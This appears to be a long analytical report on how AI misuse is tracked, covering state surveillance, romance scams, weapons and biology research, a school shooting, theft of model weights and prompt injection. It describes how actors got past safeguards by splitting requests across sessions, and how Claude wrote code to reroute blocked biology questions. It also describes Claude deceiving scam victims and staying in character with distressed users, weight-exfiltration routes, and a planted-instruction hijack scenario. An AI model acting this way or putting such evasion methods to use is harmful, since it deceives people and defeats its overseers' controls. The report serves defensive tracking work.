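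In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The groups targeted in these cases fit his view, since dissidents, minorities and exiles have long been the usual targets. But AI can still let a government watch more people in each group. When a file takes a week to write, an agency will probably start with the leaders, but it can go on to their followers once a file takes only minutes. The religious affairs files included private citizens, and Mali's platform makes nearly every phone user in the country a potential target.

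Anthropic has no earlier figures for comparison, so it is unclear how much surveillance has widened. Some of the automation is also modest. A suspected contractor for Chinese government clients (GTG-14022) processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, which one or two people could have read. A tracker should record the type of target separately from the number of people targeted, because the type could stay the same for years while the number grows quickly.

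### Scams and false employees

The dating-app studio GTG-15001 automated the conversation, the most time-consuming part of a romance scam. Claude used the studio's more than 4,700 personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, an average of up to 94 per person. Claude had instructions to move each conversation through fixed stages, never admit to being automated, and avoid requests for photos or video calls.

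The studio still needed people for about one in four profiles. These paid workers made video calls and followed users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. Another company's model suggested three replies for them to choose from. The software also tracked which users had started to suspect a bot.

OpenAI divides scams into three steps: making contact (the "ping"), stirring up emotion (the "zing") and taking the money (the "sting"). A scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", very likely run from Cambodia, used social media ads to reach Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent them to Telegram, where human scammers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Victims then paid for a series of "missions", each more expensive than the last, until the scammers demanded a large final payment and blocked them.

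"False Witness", also very likely from Cambodia, targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. It offered to recover their losses through fake law firms and a copy of an FBI website, and charged upfront fees. The evidence is stronger than for Date Bait because the FBI has issued a public warning about this scam. OpenAI says Date Bait was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it relied mainly on what the scammers typed and couldn't verify their claims.

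False job offers can also be used for espionage. OpenAI banned accounts, likely from China, used to write to American officials and policy analysts on behalf of a consulting firm, offering well-paid, undemanding work. The company found no evidence that anyone replied.

North Korean workers use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies, and their wages help fund the state. A model can write the CV, prepare interview answers and do some of the work. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) included deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases. TechRepublic's *New OpenAI Report* mentions fake résumés and, separately, says that some of the disrupted operations had connections to North Korea. A fake résumé on its own is poor evidence of a North Korean worker, because ordinary applicants also lie. Harm is also hard to establish, because the employer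 may get competent work and notice nothing, even though it has paid a hostile state and given that state's worker access to its systems.

### Where the signs appear

| Work | At the model provider | On social platforms and in app stores | Among victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | The same doctrine in hundreds of sessions; posts ordered in fixed batches; requests to remove signs of AI writing | Accounts created within the same few weeks; near-identical articles published minutes apart; a "local" news page managed from abroad | Impersonation, waves of false complaints, abusive replies |
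| Surveillance | Government report templates; lists of named people to score or profile | Mass collection of posts; fake accounts prepared for joining private groups | Often nothing until the police call, or a contact starts asking odd questions |
| Fraud | One persona instruction behind thousands of chats; translation between supervisors and scam workers | Ads that lead to private messaging apps; many apps built from the same code | Excuses to avoid video calls; fees to unlock money or a meeting |

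Developers also depend on tips from other organizations. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI, and the Russian one in Bangui after a tip from All Eyes On Wagner.

A single exchange often looks harmless because the task is ordinary. Translating a reply into American English is fine unless the sender is, for example, impersonating a lawyer. Operators also split up suspicious jobs. One Iranian actor (GTG-30006) had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but had more success when it spread the work over small web-development tasks. In the dating apps, Claude occasionally recognised in its reasoning that a user was in distress and being harmed, but it stayed in character.

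In the October edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says it looks at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated interactions. This helps, but patterns can be ambiguous too. The operator of the Kenyan campaign used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. To tell the two uses apart, an investigator has to check what the posts promote, who ordered them and whether the accounts belong to real people.

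## Weapons development and planned violence

Published cases of people using AI models to develop weapons or plan killings are rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that people who want to kill on a large scale seldom have the expertise and resources to do it. AI could supply some of the missing expertise, and a single successful biological attack could do more harm than all the fraud a tracker records, so the low count is only mildly reassuring. The cases are hard to interpret because much of the work looks like ordinary engineering or science.

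### Conventional weapons

Anthropic described six cases in September 2026 and called the people behind them a new category of threat actor.

| Who | What the work was for | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen (GTG-87001) | Guidance software for a rocket and two missile programmes | One test firing of a guided rocket, which apparently failed |
| A freelance team in Russia (GTG-27005) | A swarm of attack drones designed to select targets, including people, without human approval | Simulations, and code loaded onto real circuit boards |
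| A defence researcher in China (GTG-17002) | Planning how to jam and suppress air defences | Simulations, with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Someone linked to a Chinese arms manufacturer (GTG-17001) | A specification and a 200-page proposal for a naval anti-torpedo system | None known |
| A procurement manager in Moscow (GTG-27006) | Buying goods with military uses through third countries, to get around European trade controls | Letters to suppliers, including one about an order described as already shipped |
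| A defence intelligence writer in China (GTG-17003) | Briefings on foreign directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Intended for senior party, military or security officials |

The Yemeni cell got furthest. It used Claude instead of human software engineers, with one instance writing code, another researching and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the cell hid the software's purpose and split the work over many sessions. Within hours of the failed test, it asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon. The right entry is "effect", because the cell reached a live test but no harm has been established. The Houthi movement controls much of northern Yemen and is an obvious suspect, but Anthropic names no group, so the sponsor stays "unknown".

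In the four cases of weapons development, the actors already had the hardware and the expertise, and Claude mainly saved them programming work. That saving is probably growing, since Anthropic's Jacob Klein says in LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* that models were noticeably worse at optimising drone or missile software a year earlier. But nobody has published an estimate of how many months Claude saved any of these programmes.

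Whether all six belong in a count of misuse is also debatable. A manufacturer that designs a defence against torpedoes is doing what arms companies do in many countries, and an American company doing the same work with a model licensed for it would not appear in a threat report. The record should therefore list breaches of the provider's rules separately from evidence of planned unlawful violence. The anti-torpedo case involves a breach but no such evidence.

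### Biology

Anthropic's five biology cases all involve working scientists. The company withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Who | How they got access | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, some with military links, using a platform built for life scientists | US relay servers, resellers and a service that stores no conversations | Blocked a grant application, but not later editing work on the same research |
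| A researcher at a credible institution, working on bird flu | A rented US server and an anonymous email address | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| A scientist at a state-associated laboratory, working on relatives of smallpox | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Let Claude draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A state-supported researcher, working on venoms | Evasion of Anthropic's regional ban | Mostly did not intervene |
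| A researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme | Evasion of the regional ban | Mostly did not intervene |

In the first case, the application proposed work at a military research institute to change a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator returned within days and began sending biology questions to other developers' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code to redirect the questions because the operator presented it as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, so "blocked" in a case record means only that one model refused.

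According to Anthropic, the bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the weaker models provided mostly clerical help. The third scientist got further because the application was about weakening a virus, which the filters allow even though the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it.

The filters let the venom and toxin work through by design. They are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds with mostly medical aims. It is more troubling that the researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports.

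Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the results could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't say how many. Multiplying the figure by twelve would overstate the yearly total, because research projects last for years and the same ones would turn up every month.

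There is even less public evidence of attempts to develop chemical weapons with AI. LBC found earlier in 2026 that xAI's model Grok would tell users how to make several chemical and biological poisons. This is a finding about safeguards, and the record of misuse attempts should exclude it because a journalist ran the test, not an adversary.

### Why the request does not reveal the intent

A vaccine researcher and a weapons researcher can ask the same question, and even a researcher who honestly states its purpose may be wrong. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons while most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

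Klein told The New York Times that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. He also said Anthropic did not know whether the work at the military institute was meant for a weapon. People who do state a murderous purpose are often less sophisticated, so a tracker that counts only declared intent will mostly record the least capable actors.

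None of the five biology cases qualifies as weapons development under the rule that a case requires intended harm or theft, because Anthropic has established only that the users evaded its access rules. The record should list them as evasion of access rules with the intent "unknown", keep them out of the weapons count, and reopen them if evidence of a military purpose appears.

### What the trials measured

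Experiments can measure uplift, the difference that AI makes to what someone can achieve. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). But it was unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do anything in a laboratory that they couldn't do before.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

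This was a surprise, since experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with a slight reduction in success, no effect, or more than a doubling.

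Other limits could bias the results in either direction. The models' safety filters were off, which would tend to overstate what an ordinary account offers. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025 and the participants had only four hours of training in using them, which could understate the risk.

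Bad advice from the models clearly explains some of the failures, although many people read the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found this by going back to the participants' transcripts and notebooks. In one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and that only 12 of them succeeded, or 21 percent. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 percent. Those 29 may have been the more able participants, so the rate might not hold for everyone. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes in the advice the participants received.

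The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and that 89.6 percent had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. On one virology test, novices using models scored 28 percent, while the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices evidently get much less out of a model than it can give, and easier-to-use tools could narrow that gap even if the models don't improve.

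The newest trial adds little evidence. Reflection, an AI company, gave a few participants five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either its own Beam model or the existing Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as not statistically significant. The study had no laboratory component, and it compared two models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps beyond what the internet already provides. Reflection has begun laboratory trials, which should be more informative.

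All these studies concern novices, but Anthropic's five cases involve trained scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts may use AI to work in neighbouring disciplines. So a study that found no uplift for novices is weak evidence about whether AI would help a virologist at a military institute.

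Developers' own findings also depend on the type of user. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Anthropic was still confident that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but says it can't give this assurance for today's models. A tracker should rate novices and experts separately, and should distinguish "ruled out", "cannot rule out" and "crossed", because a developer that cannot rule out a risk has not necessarily found that its model crossed the threshold.

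A repeat of the 2025 trial with current models would be the most useful new evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in such a repeat with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it gives people tracking the risk a number to watch for.

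### Lone attackers and the police

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the messages, and some wanted to alert the police, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and banned the account. The company told reporters it had found no "credible or imminent planning", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

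The allegations have since grown more serious. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes an article alleging that ChatGPT discussed a weapon's effectiveness in a classroom. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the article's journalist also found that ChatGPT had taught the attacker to get around its safeguards. In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) reported a further claim that the chatbot gave practical advice on weapon accessories.

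The record should mark these as allegations and note the date of each conversation. Chats from before June 2025 help show what OpenAI's reviewers could have known, while later ones would mean the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT. The motive was still unclear after the attack, so the actor class is "individual", with no note about extremism. It is also unclear whether the chatbot made the attack more likely or more deadly. The attacker had reportedly built a game that simulated a mass shooting, and police had once temporarily removed firearms from the home.

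OpenAI refers only about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. At a meeting in summer 2025, its investigators argued for many more referrals, while its lawyers wanted more privacy for users. The company said an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. It had reported a Tennessee pupil who seemed to be planning a school shooting, but did not report a Texas teenager who role-played one for hours and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI employees are not aware of any violence he has committed.

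Under a rule OpenAI published in August 2025, human reviewers may refer a case if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but the company does not refer cases of self-harm (Al-Sibai, *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*).

A simple calculation supports the privacy argument. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers examine 1,000 flagged users a year and two of them will attack someone. If the reviewers recognise nine in ten future attackers and wrongly suspect one in twenty of the others, they will report about 52 people, some 50 of them harmless. A good chance of preventing a massacre may still justify fifty unnecessary police inquiries, especially if police start by checking their records instead of visiting the person.

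The requirement that a threat be "imminent" seems hard to defend. The Tumbler Ridge attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly and still made the wrong decision. Police can also combine a warning with information that OpenAI's reviewers could not see, such as earlier visits to a home and the removal of firearms.

OpenAI now says it would refer the same account to police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. Victims' families have filed seven lawsuits, and British Columbia is suing the company in California for failing to warn police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). A looser referral rule will produce more referrals even if the number of dangerous users stays the same, so a tracker should record every rule change alongside the number of referrals. OpenAI plans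 to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. If the report gives the numbers of both flagged and referred accounts, outsiders could finally calculate the share that reaches the police.

### Research, preparation and attack

A tracker needs to separate interest in violence from steps towards it. The difference lies mostly in what people do outside the conversation.

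| Stage | Weapons programme | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Study, design or simulation that also has a plausible civilian or defensive use | Questions about past attacks, or violent fiction |
| Preparation | Production or testing of a weapon, or work on delivering it | A specific victim or place, together with a weapon, a date or a rehearsal |
| Attack | Use, or attempted use, against people | The same |

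Secrecy alone is not enough to classify a case as preparation rather than research. The biologists had to hide their location to use Claude, and they might have done the same for a cancer study. Concealing the subject of the work from the people who fund or inspect it is a stronger sign of preparation, though a national programme may have ordinary reasons for confidentiality.

By these criteria, the Yemeni cell had reached preparation when it fired its rocket. The published evidence supports classifying all five biology cases only as research. The Texas teenager had a specific school as a target and apparently a gun, which is enough to classify his case as "possible preparation" and, in hindsight, to justify calling the police. The police could have found out whether the gun was real and whether he had access to it. For the virologists on the reseller platform, the deciding evidence is in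 the military institute's records of who commissioned the research and what they planned to do with the virus.

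## Theft of model weights, by intruders and insiders

Anthropic could ban the virologists on the reseller platform because their work passed through Anthropic's service. Someone who steals a model's weights and runs them elsewhere permanently escapes that control.

### What a thief gains, and what is still missing

No developer monitors a stolen copy, and the thief can alter it until it stops refusing harmful requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can already do this to open-weight models. The thief can also make unlimited copies and sell or publish them, and the developer cannot recall them.

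Distillation also gives the copier a model that the original developer can't monitor. But a distilled model usually performs significantly worse than the original, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), while a full copy of the weights has all of the original's abilities. If Zhipu had obtained the weights of Anthropic's Fable model, for example, it would have immediately had the cyber skills it struggled to collect through distillation.

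A thief still needs computing power to run a stolen model. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $1 million pays for at least 200 billion tokens, or roughly 150 billion words. Training such a model cost far more, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, though RAND thinks the thief might be able to work this out from the weights. Engineers then have to get the model running across many chips and build the software around it. A state or a large AI company already has such people, but a criminal group would have to hire them.

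Criminals also have little reason to steal a model that is no better than one they can download for free. Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at certain tasks. The most tempting targets are therefore probably models that developers restrict or haven't released.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's 2024 study is still the usual starting point for judging how a theft might happen. It lists 38 routes in nine groups.

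| Group | Routes | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using software flaws to make a machine obey the attacker |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking people out of passwords, guessing them or finding them exposed |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or a badly configured entrance |
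| AI-specific routes | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software, or imitating the model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reading signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from a planted device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Reaching the developer through its suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion, planted job candidates |

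RAND included an attack route if it found a real attack that had used it, or if enough experts vouched for it. Most of the real attacks were on other kinds of target, so the list shows possible routes rather than a count of weight thefts. The list also includes distillation, which a tracker should record separately from weight theft.

Eight of the routes are probably feasible only for attackers in the top two of RAND's operational capacity levels. Others are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

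A thief also needs only one route that works, so a developer can spend heavily on network security and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server. An assessment that averages a company's strengths and weaknesses is therefore misleading.

### Five security levels

For each level of attacker capacity, RAND describes a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
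|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, records of who used sensitive files |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
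| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production; eight layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. RAND says the first four levels can "likely" stop the operations they are meant for, but it describes SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

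The experts RAND interviewed mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about how well defenses would work against the strongest states. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder those states. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

### Could any developer stop a top state service?

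RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". In its 2026 follow-up on techniques and know-how, RAND says that the measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice and that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" them.

The best evidence on the top level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is the group's first draft standard. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft mainly addresses a developer that is close to automating AI research, whose best model would be worth more inside the company than on sale.

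Several parts of the design don't exist yet. AI chips should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer, but the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips partly depends on that computer's main processor. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. New hardware features take years to develop and suitable buildings take years to plan, so a developer can't catch up quickly after a warning.

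Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to this work, although the draft notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. If people this close to the problem are still planning for 2028 or later, it is safest to assume that no developer can now reliably stop a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states.

Developers' commitments are harder to compare. Their voluntary safety policies call for stricter security as models become more capable, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. A company's security label can be matched to a RAND level only if the company explains which attackers it expects to stop.

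For any security level a developer claims, a tracker should record which attackers it covers, whether those include insiders, which systems it applies to, and who outside the company has checked it. The systems should be listed because a developer might protect its public service well but its research computers badly. A promise to reach a level later should have its own entry.

### Limits on outgoing data

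Because frontier models are large, developers can make their weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the data centre, a defence called egress limiting. If only 10 gigabytes leave over the network, a thief on that network can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes, however they broke in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* calls this "a simple information-theoretic observation". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic uses egress limiting.

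Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights fill about 1.05 terabytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. The time needed to send them out is the size divided by the rate:

- At 100 megabytes a second, the theft takes 10,500 seconds, or about three hours.
- Under a cap of one gigabyte a day, it takes 1,050 days, or nearly three years.

The delay also gives the defender time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the thief's chance of going unnoticed for *T* days is (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 percent, that chance is about one in 38,000 for a theft that takes 1,050 days and about one in three for a theft that takes 105 days.

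These results depend on how much data a thief has to send out. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could greatly compress the weights before sending them, so a developer shouldn't base its cap on the full file size. An insider could also avoid the network by carrying a storage device out of the building. An intruder could tamper with the software that measures the traffic, which is why RAND and the SL5 Task Force both want hardware to enforce the limit.

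RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits would harm ordinary customers, and a rough calculation shows why. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a cap of one gigabyte a day would serve some 33,000 people. A service with 100 million such users would send out about three terabytes a day, nearly three times the size of the model in the example.

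A cap that tight therefore suits a model in testing or one with few customers. A popular service needs other methods as well. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that ordinary text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress its model's answers and lower the cap. It also proposes that the strongest model send only very short answers to a weaker one, which would write the full text for the customer. A developer could also let a message out only if it matches an incoming request.

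Knowing that a cap exists is of little use to a tracker without also knowing how large it is compared with the model and whether hardware enforces it.

### The public record

No public source confirms that anyone has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, although that doesn't prove it has never happened. The models whose weights are known to have leaked are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed the latter. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in.

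At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked five American AI companies about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights. Alper writes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a French version of a Reuters report, that Khanna also asked how the companies protect the weights, and that few cases of weight theft are known. If the companies answer fully and Congress publishes the replies, outsiders could for the first time compare attempts across developers.

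Unauthorised use of a restricted model is easier to document than theft of its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos, a model it had restricted to selected companies because of its hacking ability. The access came through an outside vendor's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic had so far found no breach beyond those systems.

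A worker at a contractor used their legitimate access to reach Claude Mythos and then shared the model with others, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The group guessed where the model was hosted, partly by using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a recruitment company that handled data for AI developers. The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple jobs such as building websites, perhaps to avoid attention.

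These people could use Mythos until someone shut them out, but there is no evidence that they had a copy of the model. The record should list the case as evasion of access rules with intent "unknown" and exclude it from any count of stolen weights. The same distinction applies to GTG-50020's failed attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model, since a criminal can want access without being able to run a copy.

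### The Ding case

The best-documented prosecution concerns know-how and infrastructure. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They could help a company train its own models, but they would not give it a copy of Gemini.

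In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*).

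Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The sanctions don't change the court's finding about his intent.

An analyst who classed the actor as "state" after the January verdict should have changed that entry in August. "Individual" now fits better, with a note on Ding's Chinese business links. Sources also give different counts of the stolen files in this one case. Prosecutors first cited more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, while the trial dealt with over 2,000 pages.

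The theft went on for about a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, even though it was not especially skilful. Chhabria called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

### Recruitment and coercion

Besides bribes, extortion and planted candidates, RAND lists two human routes that involve the whole organisation: pressuring the company and using access it has approved. This is why RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors.

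Ding had already begun uploading files when a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered him a job as its chief technology officer, whereas in the usual picture an agency finds an employee and then asks for secrets. In 2023, he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and later applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme. A company that watches only for approaches from outside would miss an employee who takes the files first and looks for a buyer afterwards.

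Background checks also offer limited protection against coercion. An employee with a clean record can come under pressure years after joining, for instance through relatives in another country. Letting employees report threats confidentially, without risking their jobs, may help as much as stricter checks at hiring.

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five levels, with more thorough vetting and closer monitoring for those who can get near the weights. Critical operations need two people's approval, so a briber would have to corrupt both. They call this the closest a private company can come to government clearance, and they leave open whether it is enough without the government's help.

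### Signs of a theft

According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that Ding hid his links to both Chinese companies from Google and had an intern use his identification card so that he appeared to be at the office while he was in China. Each trace he left can have an innocent explanation, and different departments might hold the evidence.

| Sign | What it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
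|---|---|---|
| Regular uploads to a personal cloud account | Insider | Careless backups |
| An outside job the employee hasn't disclosed | Insider | An unrelated side business |
| A badge opens office doors while its owner is abroad | Insider with a helper | A borrowed badge |
| Large downloads shortly before someone resigns | Insider | Someone saving personal files |
| An administrator logs in from an unknown device | Intruder with a stolen login | Travel or an emergency repair |
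| A copy of the weights on an unlisted machine | Either | A test copy nobody deleted |
| Outgoing data that matches no customer's request | Either | A backup or a faulty monitoring tool |

Combining warning signs helps much more than lowering the alarm threshold for any one of them. Thousands of engineers travel to China or have family there, and suspecting all of them would make the useful warnings hard to find. If someone uses an employee's badge in California while the employee's account is logged in from Beijing, that is a far more specific sign, whatever the employee's nationality.

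An intruder with an employee's password can look just like that employee in the logs. Whoever made an unexplained copy of the weights should therefore first be recorded as "unknown", even if the logs show a name. Investigators can check whether the named employee was at the keyboard and whether their device shows signs of a break-in.

People outside the company will usually learn of a theft from a disclosure, a prosecution or the appearance of a copy. Developers can make copies easier to identify by hiding a watermark in the weights, a pattern that shows where a copy came from. Brown and colleagues found that this takes few resources and is reasonably robust, but it only helps if somebody can examine the stolen copy. That is possible if a criminal publishes the weights, but might never be if an intelligence service keeps the model on its own machines.

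Similar answers are much weaker evidence of weight theft than matching weights, because distillation also makes one model resemble another. If a rival's new model sounds like Claude, the tracker should record the method of copying as "unknown" until someone has compared the weights.

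## Hijacked agents and tampered models

An adversary can influence what a model does without stealing it. If an agent reads web pages, emails or files, an outsider can plant instructions in them. This is called prompt injection. Someone who can get material into the training data may be able to build a hidden behaviour into the model before its release. Criminals already use prompt injection to steal from AI companies, while most of the evidence on tampering with training comes from laboratory research.

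### Why a model confuses instructions with data

The software around an agent combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools return into one text, with markers showing where each part begins. The model then predicts what should come next. Training teaches the model to follow the developer and the user and to treat a web page as information, but does not guarantee that it will. An attacker can also imitate the markers.

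A model can't ignore every instruction it reads, either. If a user asks an agent to install a program by following the manual, the agent needs the instructions in the manual. To decide which instructions to follow, the model has to infer what the user wants.

Suppose a school secretary asks an agent to compare three coach companies for a class trip and email the head teacher a recommendation. One company has put a line in pale text on its price page, telling AI assistants to recommend it and leave out the other two. The agent's software adds the text of all three companies' pages to the model's input, where that line looks like guidance on how to carry out the secretary's request. If the model follows it, the model writes an email recommending that company, and the software sends it from the secretary's account. Nobody has broken into the account, and the head teacher sees only the recommendation.

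An agent that can make payments or open pupils' records could do much more damage in the same way. One planted page can also affect every agent that reads it.

### How often planted instructions work

In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on simulated office tasks in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks for that model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose to 81 percent. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

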